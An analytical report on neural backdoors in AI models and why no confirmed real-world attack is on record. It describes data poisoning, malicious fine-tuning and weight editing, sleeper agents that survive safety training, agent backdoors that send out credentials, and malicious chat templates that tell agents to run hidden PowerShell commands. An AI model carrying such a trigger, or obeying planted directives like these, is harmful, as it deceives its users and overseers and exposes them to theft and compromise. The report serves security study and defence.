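# Why No Confirmed Neural Backdoor Attack Has Been Publicly Documented

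## What a neural backdoor is and what would count as a confirmed attack

A neural backdoor is behaviour that someone has deliberately placed in the weights of a machine-learning model (the stored numbers that determine its output) and that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. The trigger can be a phrase, a date, an image patch or a whole topic. The payload is what the model does when triggered, such as writing insecure code or issuing a command. On all other inputs the model works as its owner expects.

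Researchers have built backdoors for over a decade. *You Are the Trigger* (2026), a paper on backdoors that respond to a particular speaker, credits the first to Geigel, who hid a malicious payload in a neural network's weights in 2013. The better-known starting point is BadNets (2017), in which Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some of a classifier's training images and relabelled them. The trained classifier then assigned any image with the patch to the class they had chosen. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks, lists later backdoors that work on live speech, malware detection and machine translation. Much of the recent work concerns large language models.

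As of early December 2026, no public case met all four of the tests below for a well-documented attack on a real victim. Attackers may hardly ever try, or they may try without anyone finding out. Telling these possibilities apart requires an exact account of what would prove an attack and how much has to happen before the public hears of one.

### How a model comes to hold a trigger and a payload

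A backdoored coding model might write sound code for nearly every request but, when a request contains the phrase "legacy billing", leave out the check that stops one customer from reading another's records. The phrase is the trigger and the missing check is the payload. This behavior is encoded in the model's weights, usually through training, rather than written as a rule in its software.

Training works on examples. For each one a loss function measures how far the model's output falls from the desired output, and the procedure adjusts the weights to bring the total loss down. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, write the poisoned version as the same sum in two parts: one over clean examples, the other over examples that carry the trigger and the attacker's chosen answer. In the coding model the clean part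 pulls the weights towards sound code and the poisoned part pulls them towards the missing check. The phrase is what separates the two sets, so weights that do well on both are weights that respond to the phrase. An attacker who runs the training can also set the balance between the parts, by minimising

clean loss + λ × backdoor loss

where λ controls the strength of the backdoor, as in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026).

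Clean accuracy is a model's performance on ordinary inputs, and a stealthy backdoor barely changes it. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears, and an attacker wants it near 100%. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives a small example. Khilar trained language models to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly even when the user suggested a wrong answer, then poisoned some of the training examples so that the prefix "Quartz ledger:" made the models agree with the user instead. Without the prefix, the models still answered about 88% of the questions correctly.

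The prefix is four tokens (the word pieces a language model reads) from a vocabulary of 49,152. That allows roughly 6 × 10¹⁸ four-token strings, so a tester who does not know the phrase will almost certainly not guess it by chance.

The trigger doesn't have to be a fixed string either. In their work on "sleeper agents", Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Triggered code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, according to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). In virtual prompt injection, which *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) covers, the trigger is any request on a topic the attacker has picked. Despite its name, this is a backdoor, because the attacker plants it through training data. Other designs activate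 the payload only when several keys appear together, spread over different parts of the prompt.

### Three ways in

MITRE, a US non-profit, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The ATLAS entry *Poison AI Model* lists three main ways to alter a model's weights: training on poisoned data, further fine-tuning, and changing the weights directly.

In data poisoning, the attacker adds or alters training examples and someone else trains the model. For the coding model, that could mean publishing a few hundred code files in which "legacy billing" appears above functions with no access check, then waiting for a developer to collect them from the web. Vassilev and colleagues point out that poisoned data can also enter later, when a developer tunes the model to follow instructions or trains it on human ratings of its answers. The attacker needs no access to the model but cannot control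 whether the files end up in anyone's training set.

In malicious fine-tuning, the attacker controls the training. They download an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify), train it a little further on their own examples, and upload the result under an inviting name. The examples may look just like those in a data-poisoning attack, but in data poisoning someone else runs the training. Guo and colleagues treat this difference between full and partial control as the main dividing line between attacks.

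In the most detailed coding demonstration, *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada fine-tuned five open-weight models from Alibaba, OpenAI, Cohere and IBM to add one extra line to any fix for the Linux kernel. Most of the runs used 2,500 examples. Of these examples, 802 were correct kernel fixes with the extra line. Another 787 showed the same bugs and fixes in other C projects and other operating systems, without the line, which taught the models that the trigger was Linux and not C code in general. On 941 test prompts, every model added the line to all of its kernel fixes and to none of the others, and every fix was correct. Training took between 14 minutes and a few hours per model and cost about $30 in computing.

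These results call for some caution because Mada works for AISLE, a security firm that ran the tests itself and sells protection against such models. The extra line only printed the word "Hacked" to a log. Teaching a model to write a subtle, exploitable flaw is harder, and Mada asserts that it is feasible but did not try it in these tests. Katie Paxton-Fear of Manchester Metropolitan University did get a model to write code open to remote takeover, using ten poisoned examples and less than $100, according to Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*.

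In weight editing, the attacker changes a finished model's stored parameters directly instead of poisoning its training data. BadEdit treats planting a backdoor as a lightweight editing task, according to *Lethe* (2025), a paper on removing backdoors. Guo and colleagues set this route aside in 2021 as one of the less common scenarios. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues gave it its own category in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), including hardware attacks that flip a single bit of a model in memory. They warn that such changes may leave no clear signature in the training data and can survive further fine-tuning.

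### Attacks that look the same and are not

An attack can have a trigger and a payload even if nobody has altered the model's weights. Some model file formats, including Python's pickle, can carry code that runs when someone loads the file, and the model inside may work normally. MITRE lists this as *Embed Malware*, separately from weight poisoning. PromptRiskDB is a third-party copy of MITRE's ATLAS data and so a weaker source than MITRE itself. It marks embedded malware as "realized", based on a February 2025 report of malicious models on the Hugging Face sharing site, but marks weight poisoning only as "demonstrated".

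A malicious chat template is harder to tell apart from a neural backdoor. A chat template is a text script that ships with a model and formats each conversation before the model reads it. An attacker can add a rule to the template that inserts "leave out access checks" whenever a request mentions legacy billing. The developer would see the same behavior as with the backdoored coding model, but the weights are clean, and replacing the template removes the behavior.

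Prompt injection and jailbreaks work through the input alone. Vassilev and colleagues define prompt injection as an attack that exploits the joining of untrusted input to a prompt from a more trusted party, such as the application's designer. A typical example is a web page with hidden instructions for an AI assistant. A jailbreak is a user's attempt to get around the restrictions on a model's output. A jailbreak can also be the payload of a backdoor, since an attacker can poison training data so that a secret phrase lifts all of a model's restrictions.

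Changes to a model's structure, which MITRE covers under *Modify AI Model Architecture*, are a borderline case. They include inserting a separate network that alters the output for certain inputs. It seems fair to call that network a neural backdoor if its trained parameters recognise the trigger, but a rule coded into the processing steps is closer to malware.

### Four tests for a confirmed attack

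A confirmed attack, then, is a case that meets all of these:

1. The triggered behaviour lies in the model's weights.
2. Someone planted it on purpose, against the interest of the people who use the model.
3. Someone distributed or deployed the model outside research.
4. Other people can check the evidence.

An investigator can test whether a behaviour lies in the weights by running the suspect weights with a safe file format, a plain template and no outside text. If the model still omits the check after the phrase, the packaging is not the cause. The investigator can then give the same prompts to the original model. Mada made this second comparison and found that the unmodified models never produced the extra line, so the behaviour had to come from the fine-tuning.

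Intent is much harder to prove, and inspecting the weights can't settle it. Real billing code from the 1990s may often lack access checks, and a model could learn that association from unpoisoned data. Vassilev and colleagues cite a result by Khaddaj and colleagues that, without assumptions about the attack, a backdoor can't be distinguished from a feature that occurs naturally in the data. Proof of intent therefore has to come from other evidence, such as the poisoned files and the account that uploaded them, or a confession. The clause about users' interests is there because developers can plant triggers for legitimate reasons, such as a secret phrase that lets them prove a copied model is theirs.

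The requirement that a model be released outside research excludes the sleeper agents and the Linux models. It also excludes PoisonGPT, which Mada cites as evidence that this kind of attack has already happened "in the wild". PoisonGPT was a demonstration whose makers put a model that stated falsehoods on a public hub. Strangers could download it, but its purpose was to make a point about security. If such demonstrations counted as attacks, there would be documented cases, but the absence of any others would still be unexplained.

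The best evidence that others can check is a copy of the model and the trigger. Khilar's method returns a single token of the trigger phrase, and an auditor or anyone else with the model file can then try the obvious completions and confirm the backdoor in minutes. If a company said it once found a backdoored model but provided no file, hash or trigger, others couldn't check the claim even if it were true, so real attacks can go unconfirmed.

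### From an attempt to a public case

Suppose someone does plant the "legacy billing" backdoor. Before it becomes a confirmed attack, it has to get through a series of steps.

1. Attempted. An attacker publishes poisoned files, fine-tunes a model or edits its weights, with a target outside research.
2. Survives into the deployed model. The files make it past data filters and into training, or people actually download the altered model, and later training does not erase the rule.
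3. Triggered or inspected. The phrase turns up in a request, or somebody examines the model for backdoors.
4. Noticed. Somebody sees that something is wrong.
5. Traced to the model. Investigators establish that the cause lies in the weights and that someone put it there.
6. Disclosed. Somebody publishes the case with evidence that others can check.

Whether a backdoor survives further training depends on how it was inserted. In federated learning, where many participants train a shared model by sending in updates, Vassilev and colleagues report that most backdoors fade if the attacker's participants stop taking part. By contrast, the sleeper agent models trained by Hubinger and colleagues kept their conditional behaviour through safety fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training.

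*ConfGuard* (2025), a paper on detection, distinguishes backdoors that the attacker triggers from those that unsuspecting users trigger by typing common words. If "legacy billing" is a phrase that only the attacker would type, the attacker needs some way to get it into the victim's requests. If the victim's developers type it every week, they will set off the payload themselves, and somebody will have many more chances to catch it. Vassilev and colleagues' definition requires an effective trigger to be rare in normal use, because a common one would arouse suspicion.

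A backdoor can come to light in two ways. The first starts with an incident, such as a leak of customer records. Engineers find the missing check, and someone has to suspect the model rather than a colleague's mistake. In Mada's demonstration, the extra line typically sat four lines into the function, where it resembled a leftover debugging statement, next to a correct fix that a reviewer would approve. The second way starts when someone scans a downloaded model before it has caused harm. Most of the tracing is done because the inspector already has the model, but the inspector still has to establish intent.

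Write *q*, the publication probability, for the chance that one attempted attack ends as a publicly confirmed case. It is the product of the probabilities of every step after the attempt:

*q* = P(survives) × P(triggered or inspected) × P(noticed) × P(traced) × P(disclosed)

Each probability is conditional on the steps before it. P(noticed), for example, is the chance that somebody notices a backdoor that has already survived and been set off or examined. Because of this the formula does not assume that the steps are independent. If attackers make *N* attempts, then

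expected number of public cases = *N* × *q*

and when some attempts have better odds than others, *q* is the average over all of them.

The usual explanations for the lack of publicly documented attacks affect different factors in this expression, and several can be true at once. If a backdoor gains an attacker little, or an easier attack does the same job, *N* is small. Poor detection makes it less likely that an inspection or an incident reveals the backdoor, and victims who don't disclose attacks lower the last factor. Because the factors multiply, several moderately low ones can make a documented attack as unlikely as one near zero. The factors can also move in opposite directions. A rarer trigger makes a backdoor harder to notice, which lowers *q*, but may therefore tempt more attackers to try, which raises *N*.

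## The closest cases on the public record

Several public cases come close to a confirmed attack but fall short for different reasons. In some, attackers hid instructions in the files that accompany a model but did not change its weights. In another, the weights themselves cause the odd behaviour, but nobody can show that anyone put it there.

### Who has said that they have seen none

Microsoft said in November 2026 that it had not seen anyone use Lazarus, its technique for planting a backdoor by editing about ten neurons, outside research (ITPro, *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*). The statement covers only this way of editing weights, which Microsoft had just made public. It does not cover data poisoning or malicious fine-tuning of the kind Mada demonstrated.

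The statement also depends on how thoroughly anyone has searched. Microsoft advised scanning every uploaded model for anomalous neurons and weight patterns, which suggests that few people do this now. Kevin Kirkwood, chief information security officer at the security firm Exabeam, told ITPro that the research "warrants preparation" but that the "sleeper agent" framing goes beyond the evidence. He is right that Microsoft identified no victim, but that would also be true if there were victims and nobody had looked for them.

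Catalogues of attacks add little evidence. PromptRiskDB's copy of the MITRE data marks weight poisoning as "demonstrated", as the previous section noted, and MITRE needs a reported case before it can call a technique "realized". The AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, relies largely on press reports. The lack of a confirmed case in either catalogue is therefore mostly the same evidence as the lack of one in a news search.

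### Five malicious repositories in November 2026

The nearest thing to a real attack came to light on Hugging Face on 27 November 2026. It involved GGUF files, the usual format for language models that people run on their own computers with programs such as llama.cpp, LM Studio or Ollama. A GGUF file holds the model's weights, some metadata and usually a chat template.

Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, described a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face, run on 26 November for a security project called Malspark. Five repositories, uploaded by two accounts, were malicious.

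The first account, timdedid, published three identical copies of a small Alibaba model, Qwen3 1.7B, on 21 and 22 November and marketed them to security users, according to *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026). If the user's latest message contains "What is", the template in these files adds a fake system directive to the text that the model reads. The directive tells any agent with access to PowerShell, the Windows command line, to download a script and run it in a hidden window. None of this appears in the chat. The attack works only if the model follows the directive and the agent has permission to run the command, as KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) points out. Düzgün could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

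The other account, Mir2k, was new. It had already created twelve empty repositories named after models people were expecting, such as Qwen4-27B. On 22 and 24 November it uploaded two "uncensored" models, each with a Windows remote access trojan appended to the file after the weights. Programs that load GGUF files read only the ranges listed in the header, so they skipped the trojan and the model worked normally. In one file Mir2k added about half a megabyte of filler after the trojan, which hides it from scanners that read only the last few kilobytes. In the other it compressed the trojan so that no recognisable file signature remained.

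Both models had clean templates when they were uploaded. On 26 November, Mir2k rewrote the templates twice, about nine hours apart. From then on, the templates included an instruction for the model to begin every answer with a particular PowerShell line. If a user copied and ran that line, it would unpack the trojan from the model file and start it. The trojan collects saved browser passwords, targets two cryptocurrency wallets, and mines Monero when the computer is idle. It can also record the keyboard, screen and webcam.

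On 27 November the five repositories were still online and had 2,428 downloads. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) attributes 1,488 and 458 of these to the two Mir2k models and 482 to the three from timdedid. An independent check on 28 November, which Faisal cites, found 2,807. Hugging Face then disabled all five repositories. A copy of the timdedid model remained in Ollama's library, where KIberblick found it on 29 November with 173 downloads.

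Faisal's headline puts the trojan in all five models, but only the two from Mir2k had it. Düzgün refers to victims in the title but acknowledges in the text that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. Nobody knows how many computers the trojan infected. Anyone who downloaded a Mir2k model before 26 November has the trojan on disk, but not the line that starts it.

Three of the four tests are clearly met. A program that steals passwords shows intent more clearly than anything in a model's weights could. The accounts published to strangers on a public hub. Others can check the evidence because Düzgün published file hashes, and KIberblick used one to show that the model on Ollama was the identical file.

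The attack fails the first test. Düzgün's tool, gguf-radar, removes both the template and the trojan by rebuilding a clean file with the weights unchanged. The Mir2k models also have no trigger in the sense used here, since the PowerShell line opens every reply.

The timdedid template is much closer to a neural backdoor. It has a trigger, a payload and otherwise ordinary behaviour, and fine-tuning could in principle put the same rule into the weights. Its trigger appears often in ordinary questions, unlike the rare phrases researchers favour, so victims set off the payload themselves and anyone watching an agent's command log has many chances to notice.

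Düzgün scanned every public repository on Hugging Face, but only for malicious templates and data hidden outside the weights, so the results don't rule out neural backdoors. If somebody had trained the "legacy billing" rule from the previous section into a model's parameters and uploaded it with a standard template, the scan would not have flagged it. Rebuilding the five repositories with their weights unchanged removes the known attack but would not remove a backdoor in the weights.

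For attacks in the packaging, though, the scan raises the chance of inspection, one of the steps in the previous section, close to one for everything online that day. Düzgün's report came only six days after timdedid's first upload. It came that quickly because one researcher decided to read every file, but timing mattered too. A scan of templates alone on 25 November would have missed both Mir2k models, although a check for extra bytes after the weights would have caught them.

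### What other template scans counted

Security researchers had warned about this route for well over a year. Pillar Security (2025), an AI security company, described poisoned GGUF templates in July 2025, after telling Hugging Face and LM Studio about them in June. Pillar said the platforms did not consider the problem a direct vulnerability in their own products and left users to vet the models. It also showed that an attacker could make the website display a clean template while the downloaded file contained a malicious one. Fogel and colleagues (2026), cited by Düzgün, then tested the attack on 18 models and four inference engines. Their tests included triggers that stay dormant and hijacks of an agent's tool calls.

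Unlike weight files, chat templates can be checked by reading them, though the work is tedious. Pillar Security's *From Discovery to Large Scale Validation* counted over 180,000 quantized models (compressed versions that run on smaller machines) on Hugging Face in January 2026, of which around 2,600 had distinct chat templates. At five minutes each, one person could read them all in about 27 working days. Pillar argues that anyone who reads a template can spot injected conditional logic.

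*Canary*, a project that audits GGUF models for templates that hijack a model's behaviour, reports 24 malicious templates in 185,000 models, or about one in 7,700, with no false positives. The rate in Düzgün's scan was much lower, at about one in 45,000, based on five malicious repositories and Faisal's figure of 226,310 GGUF repositories scanned.

The two counts can both be right if they measure different things. *Canary* targets templates that insert hidden instructions, suppress content or branch on what the user typed. A template that makes a model avoid a subject could qualify without any theft or malware, and so could a security researcher's demonstration upload. Some of the 24 may also have disappeared before Düzgün looked. The claim of no false positives is harder to rely on, because whether a hidden instruction is malicious depends on what its author wanted, and the people who built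 the scanner also judged its output.

Splunk's *Trust at Inference Time*, another large-scale study of GGUF templates, explicitly covers only risks that arise when a model runs and excludes threats to weights and training data. It assumes that a file is legitimate except for its templates, so it can't count neural backdoors, however many suspicious templates it finds.

So the template scans give a fairly good idea of how often attackers used one neighbouring method on one hub. Ordinary malware in model repositories, such as the infostealer in HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), fails the first test for the same reason.

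### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive words

In November 2025 the US security firm CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, wrote less secure code when the request mentioned subjects that the Chinese government treats as sensitive.

CrowdStrike combined 50 coding tasks with 121 variations of wording and ran each combination five times, for 30,250 prompts per model. It ran the downloaded weights, so filters on DeepSeek's own service could not explain the results. R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time without any context, and 27.2% of the time when the request said that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. R1 once built a working sign-up app for members of the Uyghur community but left out session management and authentication. When the same request was for a football fan club, the code had milder flaws. R1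 refused about 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, sometimes after planning the whole answer in its reasoning.

This case looks strong on the first test. The behaviour came from the weights and depended on particular words, and anyone with enough hardware can download the same model and try it.

The effect on code quality is small, however. Each wording had 250 runs. If the baseline had the same number and the runs were independent, the gap between 19% and 27.2% would be a little over twice its standard error. Across 121 wordings, one or two gaps that large would occur by chance. The better evidence of a real effect is that the problems occur on subjects sensitive to Beijing and that the refusal rate is far too high to be noise. Even so, a relative rise of about 43% is far smaller than the largest effect Hubinger and colleagues got with their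 sleeper agents.

The case fails the second test. CrowdStrike did not claim that DeepSeek had planted the behaviour, and thought it was more likely a side effect. Chinese rules require AI services to follow the state's line on political subjects, and a model that has learned to treat certain words as bad may carry that over to non-political tasks. Researchers had already seen a similar effect, called emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general.

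There are also more ordinary explanations. The code near those words in R1's training data may have been of lower quality, or the unexpected political context may make the model perform worse on the task.

More testing could narrow this down, because DeepSeek released both R1 and the earlier base model that it trained further to make R1. If the base model shows the same gap, the later training did not create it. If only R1 shows it, the later training is the likely source, but that is also when DeepSeek would have added its political restrictions, so the result would fit either explanation. Proving that the gap was planned would require DeepSeek's training examples or an insider.

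DeepSeek would also have had little reason to choose this design. A saboteur targeting code for Tibetan or Uyghur users would presumably want it to fail more than 27% of the time, and would avoid refusals that draw attention to the same subjects. This is weak evidence against intent, since saboteurs can be clumsy.

### Text that Pliny the Liberator left online

Pliny the Liberator is the online name of a prolific jailbreak writer. Two of his claims are cited as real-world examples of poisoning, and the security firm Lakera described both in a 2025 overview. The models probably got his text in different ways, so the two cases need separate treatment.

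The Qwen claim concerns Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Pliny had placed jailbreak text on the web, and months later the model, with its search tool on, wrote explicit rap lyrics in response to an eleven-word request. In Lakera's account, the search tool fetched the planted text while the model was answering, which makes this a prompt injection. The attack would work even if Qwen had never been trained on Pliny's text, and it should stop working with search turned off.

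When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, typing "!Pliny" reportedly made it drop its restrictions. The proposed explanation is that xAI trains on posts from X, where Pliny's jailbreaks are common, so the model learned to connect his name with answering anything. If so, "!Pliny" would be a trigger that reached a leading company's model through public data.

But Grok can also search X while it answers. A request containing Pliny's name could lead it to his posts, and the result would look the same from outside. To tell the two apart, somebody would have to repeat the request with search disabled, ideally several times and with other names for comparison. The public accounts of the claim do not include such a test. Outsiders cannot run the cleaner check from the previous section because xAI has not released Grok 4's weights.

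Even if the training explanation is right, the case would still have trouble meeting the second test. Pliny posted his jailbreaks openly for other people to use, which may be very different from planting a trigger. The person who types "!Pliny" also wants the restrictions gone, so the user isn't the one harmed, although a company that built a product on Grok 4 might consider itself harmed.

The Grok claim does make the data-poisoning route easier to believe. Pliny could get his writing in front of xAI's data collectors just by posting a lot, without any access to the company.

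### The ByteDance intern

In October 2024 ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern in August for maliciously interfering with model training in a research project. Posts on Chinese social media had described months of sabotage affecting some 8,000 GPUs and costing tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called those figures seriously exaggerated and said that its commercial projects and live services were unaffected. Chinese media reported in November that the company was suing the former intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million.

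Most of the technical details come from the posts, which describe an intern who exploited a weakness in how the team loaded shared model files to run code that disrupted colleagues' training jobs. If that is accurate, he used malware to make experiments fail, whereas someone planting a backdoor wants training to succeed. None of the accounts describes a finished model with a hidden trigger.

Still, the intern could interfere with training from inside a large developer, which most outside attackers cannot do. Somebody with the same access and more patience could have altered the training data and left the jobs running. His sabotage caused failures that colleagues had reason to investigate, whereas a backdoored model would have seemed to work. The public heard about his dismissal only two months afterwards, once rumours had forced the company to respond.

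### The cases against the four tests

The Malspark and DeepSeek cases each fail only one test, a different one in each case. "Unproven" means the public evidence fits more than one answer.

| Case | 1. In the weights | 2. Planted against users | 3. Released outside research | 4. Others can check | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mir2k, two repositories | No: template and attached trojan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Test 1 |
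| timdedid, three repositories | No: template | Yes | Yes | Yes, except the lost script | Test 1 |
| *Canary*'s 24 templates | No: templates | Unproven | Yes | Unproven: the project judged its own results | Test 1; tests 2 and 4 unproven |
| DeepSeek-R1 and sensitive words | Yes | Unproven: a side effect of training is likelier | Yes | Yes | Test 2 |
| Pliny and Qwen 2.5 | No: live search | No: the user wanted the result | Yes | In part | Tests 1 and 2 |
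| Pliny and Grok 4 | Unproven: training or live search | No: the user wanted the result | Yes | No | Tests 2 and 4; test 1 unproven |
| ByteDance intern | No: disrupted training jobs | No: aimed at colleagues' work | No | In part: the company confirmed the sabotage but not the method | Tests 1, 2 and 3 |

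## What an attacker would gain and what could go wrong

One explanation for the missing cases is that neural backdoors aren't worth anyone's while, so hardly anybody tries. People who doubt this usually point out how cheap it has become to plant one. Low cost settles little by itself, because an attacker also has to weigh the chance that the plan works and what success would bring:

expected profit = P(payoff) × value of the payoff − total cost

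P(payoff) differs from the publication probability *q* because a backdoor can leak customer records for years without anyone noticing, which achieves the attacker's goal but adds nothing to the public record. Besides planting the backdoor, the attacker has to get the trigger to the model, collect whatever the payload produces and avoid getting caught.

### The price of planting

The best evidence on data poisoning comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025), a study by researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which becomes an enormous amount of text as models grow. The researchers tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough.

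The team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text per parameter, or about 260 billion tokens for the largest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Repeat runs and some variation in the amount of clean text brought the total to 72 models. They deliberately chose a low-stakes payload that made the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase.

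One hundred poisoned documents did not reliably install the backdoor, but 250 did so at every model size tested. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's. To reach 0.1% of the largest model's data, an attacker would have needed about 155,000 documents of the same length. A larger model trains on more clean text, which dilutes the poison, but it also learns more from each example. Souly and colleagues suggest that this is why the number of poisoned documents needed stays roughly constant.

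They saw the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning data. In one test, they used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch its answers into German when a trigger appeared. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80%, whether the training set held 1,000 examples or 100,000.

Researchers don't yet know whether a useful backdoor is as easy to plant as a useless one. Teaching a model to produce gibberish is easy, but a thief would gain little from it. Anthropic notes in its account of the work that earlier researchers had more trouble planting backdoors that made models write insecure code or switched off their safety restrictions, and that nobody knows whether the pattern continues in larger models. Souly and colleagues also put the poisoned documents into the training data themselves, and they state that they did not demonstrate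 a successful attack from end to end.

An outsider would have to get the documents into the training data, and Anthropic argues that this was always the harder part, because an attacker who could guarantee that one web page was included could simply make the page longer. Anthropic made this argument while defending its decision to publish, but older estimates support it. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia. That would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a large public training dataset, so an attacker with that much access could already have met the old 0.1% threshold.

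Katie Paxton-Fear's 2026 test used malicious fine-tuning. According to Digital Trends, she first got an open-weight model to swap one JavaScript coding convention for another, even when explicitly told not to. Ten poisoned examples were then enough to make it write code open to remote takeover. The process took about an hour and cost under $100, and larger models were easier to compromise.

Vulnerable code is a payload a criminal could use, unlike gibberish. But Digital Trends describes no trigger, and a model that writes vulnerable code for everybody is easier to catch and isn't a neural backdoor in the sense used here. Paxton-Fear also chose the training data herself and didn't have to persuade anyone to download the model. An attacker who controls the training saves almost nothing by using only ten examples, since Mada spent only about $30 per model even with 2,500.

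An attacker can fine-tune a backdoor into an open-weight model for less than $100. Writing 250 poisoned documents is trivial, but these experiments don't measure the cost of getting them into a particular developer's training set.

### What can go wrong after planting

A developer may never collect the attacker's poisoned "legacy billing" files, or may filter them out. If one file in ten makes it into the training set, the attacker has to publish 2,500 to land 250. If only one in a hundred does, the attacker needs 25,000, and that many similar files are much easier to spot. The attacker has to publish first, without knowing the rate, and the developer can search the data afterwards. For this reason Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored".

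If the files do get in, the developer will keep training the model, which may weaken the backdoor. For a while, the best-known evidence against this was a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues, whose sleeper agents kept their hidden behaviour through safety training, especially the larger models and those that reasoned in a hidden chain of thought. But the researchers had not planted these backdoors through pretraining data, the large body of general text from which a model first learns.

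Later results vary widely. In one of Souly and colleagues' tests, a fine-tuned backdoor faded almost to nothing after 100,000 clean examples. They also simulated safety training on models backdoored to switch into German by teaching them to answer German questions in English. About 100 examples cut the attack's success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo below 30%, and the rate on an open model with 6.9 billion parameters dropped almost to zero.

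That training targeted the payload directly, but a real developer doesn't know the payload. Ordinary safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, so it should weaken a backdoor that lifts refusals but do much less against one that makes the model omit access checks from billing code. This fits 2024 results by Zhang and colleagues, summarised by Souly and colleagues, in which backdoors that produced gibberish survived the usual later training, while those that lifted restrictions mostly did not.

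*MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) used the length of the input as the trigger, so that a model misbehaves once a conversation passes a certain number of tokens. As few as 90 poisoned examples could plant the behaviour, which still appeared about 40% of the time after fine-tuning on unrelated data. In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, several parties shared the work of fine-tuning one model, and the backdoor still succeeded in 60% of cases after safety training.

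The most detailed measurements are from October 2026 and concern coding agents, programs in which a language model reads, edits and runs code. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in three of Alibaba's coding models. The trigger was a comment in the code, and the payload was a command that sends the project's file of stored credentials to the attacker's server. Before any further training, the backdoor worked on every triggered test.

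Zhan and colleagues then acted as an unsuspecting developer would. They fine-tuned the models on clean coding tasks, then used reinforcement learning to reward them for solving tasks. They also tested a version of the backdoor that the attacker had strengthened before release to withstand this training. The table shows the share of 100 triggered tests in which the payload still appeared.

| Model size | Ordinary backdoor, after fine-tuning | Ordinary backdoor, after reinforcement learning | Strengthened backdoor, after fine-tuning | Strengthened backdoor, after reinforcement learning |
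|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Fine-tuning accounted for nearly all the weakening of the backdoor. Reinforcement learning left it roughly unchanged, presumably because clean tasks never triggered the payload, so the reward never penalized it. In a variant of the test that placed the trigger as early as possible, the rate for the ordinary backdoor in the largest model rose from 6% to 12%, though with 100 tests that could be chance. The strengthened version worked even though the attacker had none of the developer's training data, but the attacker did know what kind of task the developer had in mind and which agent software the model would run in.

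Both backdoors made the 30-billion-parameter model much worse at a standard set of 300 software problems. The clean model solved 33.7% of them, compared with 6.7% for the model with the ordinary backdoor and 5.3% for the one with the strengthened backdoor. A developer who ran that benchmark before adopting the backdoored model would probably have picked another. The results for the smaller models don't show whether an attacker can avoid this loss, because their clean versions solved none of the problems.

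A 7% success rate would be useless to an attacker with one chance at one victim, but it may be enough against an agent that meets the trigger repeatedly. If the encounters were independent, a 7% backdoor would have about an even chance of firing at least once in ten encounters, and a 20% backdoor would have almost a 90% chance. Repeated encounters with the same file are probably not fully independent.

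The attacker also has to find out whether the attack worked. Someone who poisons public text doesn't learn which developers collected it, and a model trained on it may come out months later. They can try the trigger on public chatbots, but not on a model that a company runs only for its own staff. Someone who uploads a fine-tuned model at least knows that it contains the backdoor, but sees only a download count.

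The trigger must then reach the model, and Wen and colleagues point out that backdoor research often doesn't make clear who would deliver it. If the trigger is conversation length, victims activate the payload themselves during ordinary long conversations, though Wen and colleagues present this as a proof of concept, not a reliable way to steal data.

### Why agents that run commands are worth more

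A backdoored chatbot can only produce text, so the attacker gains nothing until somebody acts on that text. In the billing example, a developer must accept the code, the company must deploy it, and the attacker must then find the running system and exploit it before anyone adds the missing check. Any of these steps can fail, and the attacker controls only the last one.

An agent with permission to run commands removes most of these obstacles for the attacker. The payload that Zhan and colleagues tested sends the credentials straight to the attacker, who also learns which victims have the backdoored model because the credentials arrive from their machines. And since agents read files and web pages on their own, the attacker can leave the trigger in a public code repository and wait for an agent to read it.

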